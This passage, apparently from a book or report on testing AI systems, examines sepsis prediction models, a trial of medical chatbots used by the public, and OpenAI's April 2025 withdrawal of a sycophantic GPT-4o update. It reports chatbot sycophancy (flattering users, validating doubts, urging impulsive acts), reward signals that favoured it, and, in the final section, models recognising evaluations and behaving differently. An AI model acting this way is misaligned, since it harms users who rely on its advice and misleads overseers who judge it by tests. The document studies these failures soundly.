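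The method may also have somewhat understated the model's performance. The team took each patient's highest score in the period, and half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, which could give them many more chances to reach a high score.

Epic responded by pointing to other organisations that had used the model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. In 2021, the company had cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that found lower mortality after the hospital introduced the alerts. Such a study can test whether the alerts help patients, which accuracy figures don't measure, since even a mediocre alert might make staff more watchful. But the Prisma study compared periods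 before and after the alerts were introduced and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If a campaign against sepsis leads staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if nobody's care improves.

### Three definitions and the same patients

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of sepsis definition affects measured performance, as Kamran's team had done for timing. They ran Epic's revised model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of one health system in the northeastern US and scored the same predictions against three definitions. Medicare's definition requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3, the international definition that most researchers use, combines suspected infection with worsening organ function.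 The definition used for public health surveillance also requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare quality measure | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The choice of definition changed the area under the curve by up to 0.09, less than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Each definition also sets the onset at a different time, and the area was higher for definitions with a later onset. Some of the apparent effect of the definition may therefore be another effect of timing, although three definitions are too few to establish this.

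None of the three relies on billing codes, so the experiment does not measure the exact difference between Epic's test and Michigan's. The experiment and Kamran's results together suggest that timing mattered more than the definition of a case.

### Differences between hospitals

A hospital's mix of patients also affects how well the model works. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) compared the original model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals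 with less severe cases.

These features tend to occur together. A large referral hospital treats more cancer and more sepsis than a small community one, so a comparison of nine hospitals can't easily show which feature is responsible. The area under the curve probably falls when many patients without sepsis also have fever, low blood pressure and failing organs, because the model has more trouble distinguishing them from patients with sepsis. A higher rate of sepsis does not in itself lower the area under the curve.

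Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original model at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition at all of them. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so one hospital could have found the model nearly worthless while another confirmed Epic's figures.

Results also depend on whether a study includes people who visit the emergency department and go home. They made up 68 percent of the encounters in Dutta's study, and most are easy to recognise as low-risk. For Sepsis-3, the revised model's area under the curve was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospitalised patients, so the model's task was harder than in most of the newer studies.

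### The revised model

Epic changed several things that critics had blamed for the original model's results. It trained the revised version on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and it lets each hospital adjust it using its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. Because the health systems could choose different thresholds, the team compared them at the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases.

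| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

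This time, Epic's own tests predicted field performance quite well. They gave an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model scored slightly below that range at one health system and above it at two. It also beat the original model at all four health systems. The timing problem had mostly gone too, since the area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

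Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant decline before treatment. But their figure for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, so the revised model's performance may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions.

The model ranked patients well, but the hospitals could not all use the same alert threshold. Epic recommends starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, that would catch fewer than 60 percent of sepsis cases, while at Emory it would catch more but produce more false alerts. A hospital can find its own threshold by running the model for a few months without showing staff the scores, as Dutta's team did.

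Silent running also avoids a problem in Wong's study, where staff were already receiving the alerts. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the revised model, which suggests the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

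As in the eye-screening studies, the accuracy figures leave out some difficult cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as cases without a warning, the share of cases the model caught there falls from 60 to about 42 percent.

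How early a warning comes may matter more to patients than any of these figures. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, the typical warnings at Emory and MetroHealth came too late. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey than on a busy ward, so the true interval between treatment and onset could be shorter.

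### One patient or many predictions

Most of these studies give each patient a single result, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model both once per patient and hourly, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not adjusted it to their patients. The per-patient evaluation found an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. The hourly evaluation, which checked whether a recent high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours, found an average area under the curve of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one.

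The result per patient is close to Epic's own and to those of the hospitals that had adjusted the model, so local adjustment may matter less than Epic's 2021 reply implied. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the result per patient is too favourable. For a patient with sepsis, they counted only scores from the last eight hours before onset and so ignored earlier false alerts. For other patients they counted the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

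Neither method exactly matches what staff experience. A nurse who has checked a patient does not need to start again when the next score arrives, so the figure of 24 probably overstates the work. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle's team simulated eight hours of muting, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, apparently because an early false alert often silenced a later correct one.

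### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

A different model, Sepsis Watch, has kept its accuracy at new hospitals. Duke Health in North Carolina developed it, and Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio. They reported areas under the curve from 0.906 to 0.960 in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The departments belonged to a community health system, whose patients and routines probably differed from those at Duke's university hospital.

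Most of the researchers work at Duke, so this test was less independent than the Michigan test of Epic's model. They also tested Sepsis Watch only in emergency departments, where prediction seems to be easiest. In Dutta's study, Epic's revised model had an area under the curve of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Ohio results are good evidence of how Sepsis Watch would perform in another emergency department, but a hospital that wants to use it on its wards would need to test it there.

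## Medical chatbots tested alone and with members of the public

A sepsis model takes its data from hospital records, but a medical chatbot gets its information only from what its user types. The user then has to understand the answer and decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much these steps reduced accuracy. When three large language models received written medical cases directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Members of the public who used the same models on the same cases did so less than 34.5 percent of the time.

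### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about falling ill in everyday life, including one in which a student develops a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became an answer key.

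Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. Researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was in the key.

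The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, which implies that the control group had a success rate between 40 and 50 percent. About 43 percent of participants chose the right course of action, with no significant difference between the groups. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

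Choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the chatbots' accuracy fell much less on that task when members of the public used them. Even without users, though, the models chose correctly in only 56.3 percent of cases. Part of the larger drop in accuracy on conditions may come from the scoring, which favoured long answers. Participants who had used a chatbot named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well have named more.

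### Where the right answer was lost

The team searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much accuracy was lost before participants wrote their final answers. The table's last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions per answer.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer |
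|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Out of 100 typical conversations, about 69 included a relevant condition, compared with 95 when the models were given the case directly. At most 34 or 35 of the users named a relevant condition in their answer, so about half of those who had seen one left it out. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, but its users named the fewest. A developer who scored only the chatbot's messages could therefore have picked the model that helped people least, although the differences between the three models were small.

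The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of such a bleed. But the symptoms they both described can also indicate meningitis, so GPT-4o should have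 recommended urgent care to the second person too.

Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of the suggested conditions, 34.0 percent were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of the conditions users put in their answers, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. *But it sounded confident* reports somewhat better lay judgement. Its participants generally recognised accurate chatbot advice and often, though not always, noticed inaccurate advice. They were judging whether advice was accurate, which may be easier than choosing between several plausible conditions. Disclaimers only modestly increased their willingness to seek a second opinion.

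Asking users for their opinion of the chatbot would not have shown how accurate their answers were. GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming conditions.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loss into three parts. Accuracy fell from 95 to 83 percent when the models received a single message written by a participant instead of the doctors' text. It fell to 64 percent over a full conversation, and to 34 percent in the participants' final answers. The second drop is surprising, since a conversation lets the model ask for missing facts. One possible reason is that several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and received narrow answers. Raman and colleagues caution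 that the size of each part depends on the order of the changes, and that the numbers may not apply to other studies.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean's team checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The team selected 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario.

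Some topics had very few questions, such as tinnitus with six and bleeding around the brain with ten. A model's score on those topics could change a lot by chance, which weakens any correlation. With only three models, the comparison also can't establish whether exam scores would help a buyer choose between a good model and a bad one. It does show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users.

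The second test replaced each participant with a simulated patient. The team told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. The team ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, which produced 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, doing better than real people on both. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same case and chatbot often made different choices.

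Simulated results were only weakly related to real ones across scenarios. If GPT-4o's simulated users did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, its real users did only about 3 points better. The relationship was similar for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+. There was no relationship for naming medical conditions. These estimates are based on ten scenarios per model and have wide margins of error.

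The simulation reproduced part of the problem. Accuracy at naming conditions fell from 94.9 to 60.7 percent, more than half of the drop seen with real people, so a developer who ran it would have learned that information is lost in conversation. For the course of action, however, the simulated patients did as well as the models alone, so the simulation would not have revealed the problem there. A likely reason is that a language model told to have no medical knowledge still has it and can use it to identify good advice.

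Simulated users have the same weakness outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. The agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users also rated the agents more favourably.

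Simulated patients can still be useful for finding faults before release, because a fault found in simulation is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often it would occur in the field. *SIM-UT* (2026) built simulated patients from real conversations in Kenya, South Africa and India, had local staff check them, and used them to test medical triage chatbots. It reports that this reduced but did not eliminate the failures that reached real users, and it recommends live monitoring after release. The scoring was also open to dispute. When a chatbot in Kenya sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of treating it as an emergency, the evaluators counted the answer as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. Replaying real past conversations to a new model avoids invented users, but the people in them can't react to the new model's answers.

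### How far the Oxford result carries over

Bean's experiment was itself a test that differed from real use. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, so they felt neither pain nor fear. Doctors had written their scenarios, which gave them all the important facts in clear language. But real patients can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and they have more reason to read the advice carefully. It isn't clear whether they would do better or worse overall. The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the absolute scores, since both groups were acting.

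The scenarios also mostly covered common conditions, which people may recognise or easily look up. Chatbots might help more with rare ones. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. But the students had medical training, so they probably knew which facts to give the model and how to judge its suggestions. The trial can't separate the effect of their training from that of the harder cases.

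Newer models have far surpassed the three chatbots. heise's *Medicine* describes a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised tools for clinicians, and these models too have since been overtaken. Gemini answered 97.4 percent of US licensing exam questions correctly, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. But the three chatbots, tested alone in 2024, already named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. A newer model would improve on Bean's results mainly by asking better questions and explaining its answers more clearly, which an exam does not test.

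Some evaluations of newer systems still leave users out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases, which it had to sort into four levels of urgency. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports tests of five other models with messages phrased as a patient might write them and free-text answers instead of a forced choice. The average scores in the two formats were 63.6 and 70.1 percent, a sizeable difference for a change in wording and answer format alone. Neither study measured what a person would have done with the advice.

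### Chatbots that interview the patient

In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google tested a remedy for incomplete information with people who had real symptoms. They recruited Fitbit app users in the United States, 13,917 of whom completed at least one conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. The team randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four kept asking questions, either from a standard medical interview or chosen by the model.

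A conversation counted as accurate if the person's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. Accuracy was on average 27.6 percent higher in the four versions that asked questions, and each was significantly more accurate than the user-led version. Versions based on the standard interview reached 77.5 percent and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports Bean's finding that users leave out information the model needs, and suggests that developers can recover much of that information by having the chatbot ask questions, without using a more knowledgeable model.

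The study did not test whether people understood or used the suggestions, the stage at which Bean's participants lost the most accuracy. It also relied on people to report their own diagnoses, and only 1,228 (9 percent) did. Clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases and judged the chatbot's lists more accurate than the ones that other clinicians made from the same transcripts. But the clinicians who made those lists could not question or examine the patients, as they would in an ordinary appointment.

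*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot also from Google, at a Boston primary care practice. AMIE interviewed 100 patients up to five days before an urgent appointment, then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received a transcript and a summary of the interview.

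For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, the researchers compared AMIE's list with the diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. That diagnosis was on the list in 90 percent of cases and first on it in 56 percent. Doctors who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians. But they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

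AMIE had previously matched or outperformed doctors in simulated consultations with trained actors, so these simulations predicted the quality of its diagnoses in the clinic fairly well. Actors resemble patients more closely than exam questions do, and AMIE led the interview in both settings.

But the clinic study was much more protected than everyday use. A doctor watched every conversation live and corrected errors with the patient afterwards. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. Patients had to speak English, use a computer instead of a phone and have a single complaint that was neither an emergency nor a mental health problem. They all had appointments already, so they didn't have to decide from the chatbot's advice whether to seek care, a decision that more than half of Bean's participants got wrong.

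Trained staff don't always benefit either. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues on health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. Advice from a language model led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes the model helped write. But they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

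### The dispute over clinical benchmarks

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them. They say that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, and policies that reward developers for running them.

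An earlier abstract of *Position* said that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", while the final one says that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The final wording is more categorical but easier to defend, because a benchmark can predict part of a system's performance, as the test on stored photographs did for Google's eye-screening software, and still not be enough to justify deploying it.

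Other researchers are more optimistic about improving benchmarks. In *Position*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that medical benchmarks can and should be tested empirically to see whether they measure the real tasks they are meant to represent. By that standard, MedQA's failure in Bean's study is evidence against using licensing exam questions, and a benchmark built from patients' own messages might do better.

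Raman and colleagues take a position between these two. They attribute 31 of the 61 percentage points lost in Bean's study to differences that a better benchmark could reproduce: who writes the message and whether there is a conversation. They attribute the other 30 points to what users do with the answer, which they say only studies of people can measure. This split may be less firm than it looks, because the 30 points are whatever the first two differences did not explain. Researchers might also learn to simulate how people ignore or misread advice, though they would need data from real users to build and check the simulation.

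Prospective trials are still rare. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. Such trials need not be slow or expensive. The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,347 patient visits in about twelve weeks, and the language model cost four US cents per patient.

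Bean's team collected its data in under eight weeks in 2024, but released a preprint only in 2025 and the journal article in February 2026, when the models were out of date. A developer that ran the same experiment on its own model before release would have the results in time for them to affect the release decision.

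## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT on users before releasing it in April 2025, and they liked it. Three days after completing the release, the company began withdrawing the version because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. None of the company's release tests had measured sycophancy, and users tended to give sycophantic answers higher ratings.

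### Release and withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model and one of the three in the Oxford experiment. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

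Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas.

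Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names one from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was the version from late March 2025. OpenAI's description, "the previous GPT‑4o version", fits March better. The March version was apparently too sycophantic as well, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it can hardly explain all of them.

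### The checks before release

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They compared these in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Expert staff also tried the update. The table lists OpenAI's usual checks, as the company describes them, with the results reported by OpenAI and by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

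| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of messages | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and followed OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
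| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI says it had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Its personality tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, but the April update could harm someone who asked an honest question and believed the answer.

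Sycophancy was already a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own published principles discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of its release process. The company explained that far more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the previous year, and that such advice had not been a primary focus. Its tests therefore did not reflect how people had come to use the product.

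Testing for sycophancy might not have been enough. A common method is to ask "Are you sure?" after a model makes a correct statement and see whether it backs down, but a model could pass that test and still praise a bad business plan.

### User ratings in training and testing

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

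An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval would look harmless when tested separately but would together reverse the ranking. OpenAI had tested many of its changes separately before combining them, and says each had looked beneficial.

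OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither of its accounts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside OpenAI similarly concluded that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

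Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures in the A/B test, so the test was not an independent check on the training. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, a high approval rate would look like success. The test also compared the new version with the one already in use. If Altman was right that the March version was sycophantic too, it could at most have shown that the April version was more sycophantic.

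Later research supports the idea that users can approve of harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways they often regretted. Ratings therefore seem least useful when users don't notice the harm.

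That analysis could not show how the same people would have rated a less agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to showing this with an experiment on imagined conflicts. Sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of the answer's quality by 0.63 points and their willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.82 points. They also raised participants' conviction that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34 points. An A/B test that recorded only ratings and return visits would have favoured the sycophantic version.

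### Short exchanges and rare harms

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given right after a response can't reflect what happens if the user later quits a job or confronts a relative on the chatbot's advice.

Tests with one message and one answer also leave out pressure from the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. The rate also varied widely by subject, reaching 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. But only about 6 percent of all conversations sought personal guidance, and 9 percent of those contained sycophancy, or about one in 185 of all conversations. Even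 if every affected user had objected, an average rating across all conversations would barely have changed.

A small A/B test can also miss rare harms. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people on each version would include about seven such people per version. If the new version doubled the number to 14, the test probably could not distinguish the increase from chance, which alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Harmful answers to these people would be even rarer.

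The flattery was common enough for users to complain about it right away, so rarity doesn't explain why OpenAI missed it. People in the A/B test had presumably seen it too. The test used the actual product and real users asking their own questions, so it closely resembled field use in most respects, but it measured the wrong outcome. It may even have predicted average approval correctly, since the complaints after the release came from the most vocal users.

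### The testers' warning

The A/B test and the expert trials gave OpenAI conflicting evidence. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test finding, but a company has less excuse for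 overruling a specific concern than a vague one.

Willison (2025), who writes a technology blog, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. The testers were right about this update, and they were better placed than the A/B users to notice the problem because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's principles. However, OpenAI has not said how often its testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out well. If they objected to most updates, following their advice every time would have blocked many good ones. A specific test for sycophancy would have let OpenAI check the testers' impression before deciding.

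### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates with their known limitations.

In October 2025, OpenAI published new tests after working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Its regular safety tests now cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

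Usage figures still influenced the company's decisions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### How well sycophancy tests predict use

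OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy measurements from before release and from live use. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64 percent. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. The fixed test therefore predicted the improvement quite well, even though OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have taught the model to do well only on similar messages.

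These A/B tests were the same kind of live comparison that had failed in April, but this time OpenAI scored the answers for sycophancy instead of relying on users' approval. The live results were preliminary and don't show whether users made better decisions.

Predictions were less consistent for related problems in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two new models with their immediate predecessors.

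| Model and behaviour | Fixed test | Early live measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The fixed test and the live measurement agreed in two of the four comparisons, and the only live result with high confidence contradicted the fixed test. OpenAI explains that the fixed tests are close to a worst case because they typically use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models. A model can get worse in such conversations while improving in ordinary ones, so a developer needs both results.

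Anthropic uses a similar stress test for sycophancy. It gives a new model part of a real conversation in which an older version of Claude was sycophantic, presents the earlier answers as the new model's own, and grades how the new model continues. On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Because Anthropic chose the conversations for older models' failures, the test may favour new models, and it doesn't measure how often they are sycophantic in ordinary use.

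A developer that tests a model without memory and releases it with memory could underestimate sycophancy substantially, by an amount that depends on the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The students had talked only to GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other models were tested with information from a different model's conversations.

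## AI models that recognise when they are being tested

A developer who finds that memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic can switch memory on in the next test. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct, because the model may be responding to the test itself. The volunteers at the Maryland checkpoints knew they were in a trial, but the face-matching software processed their pictures exactly as it would a traveller's. A language model, by contrast, can use anything in its input, including signs that an evaluator wrote it, so it can behave differently in a test and in real use even when the task is the same.

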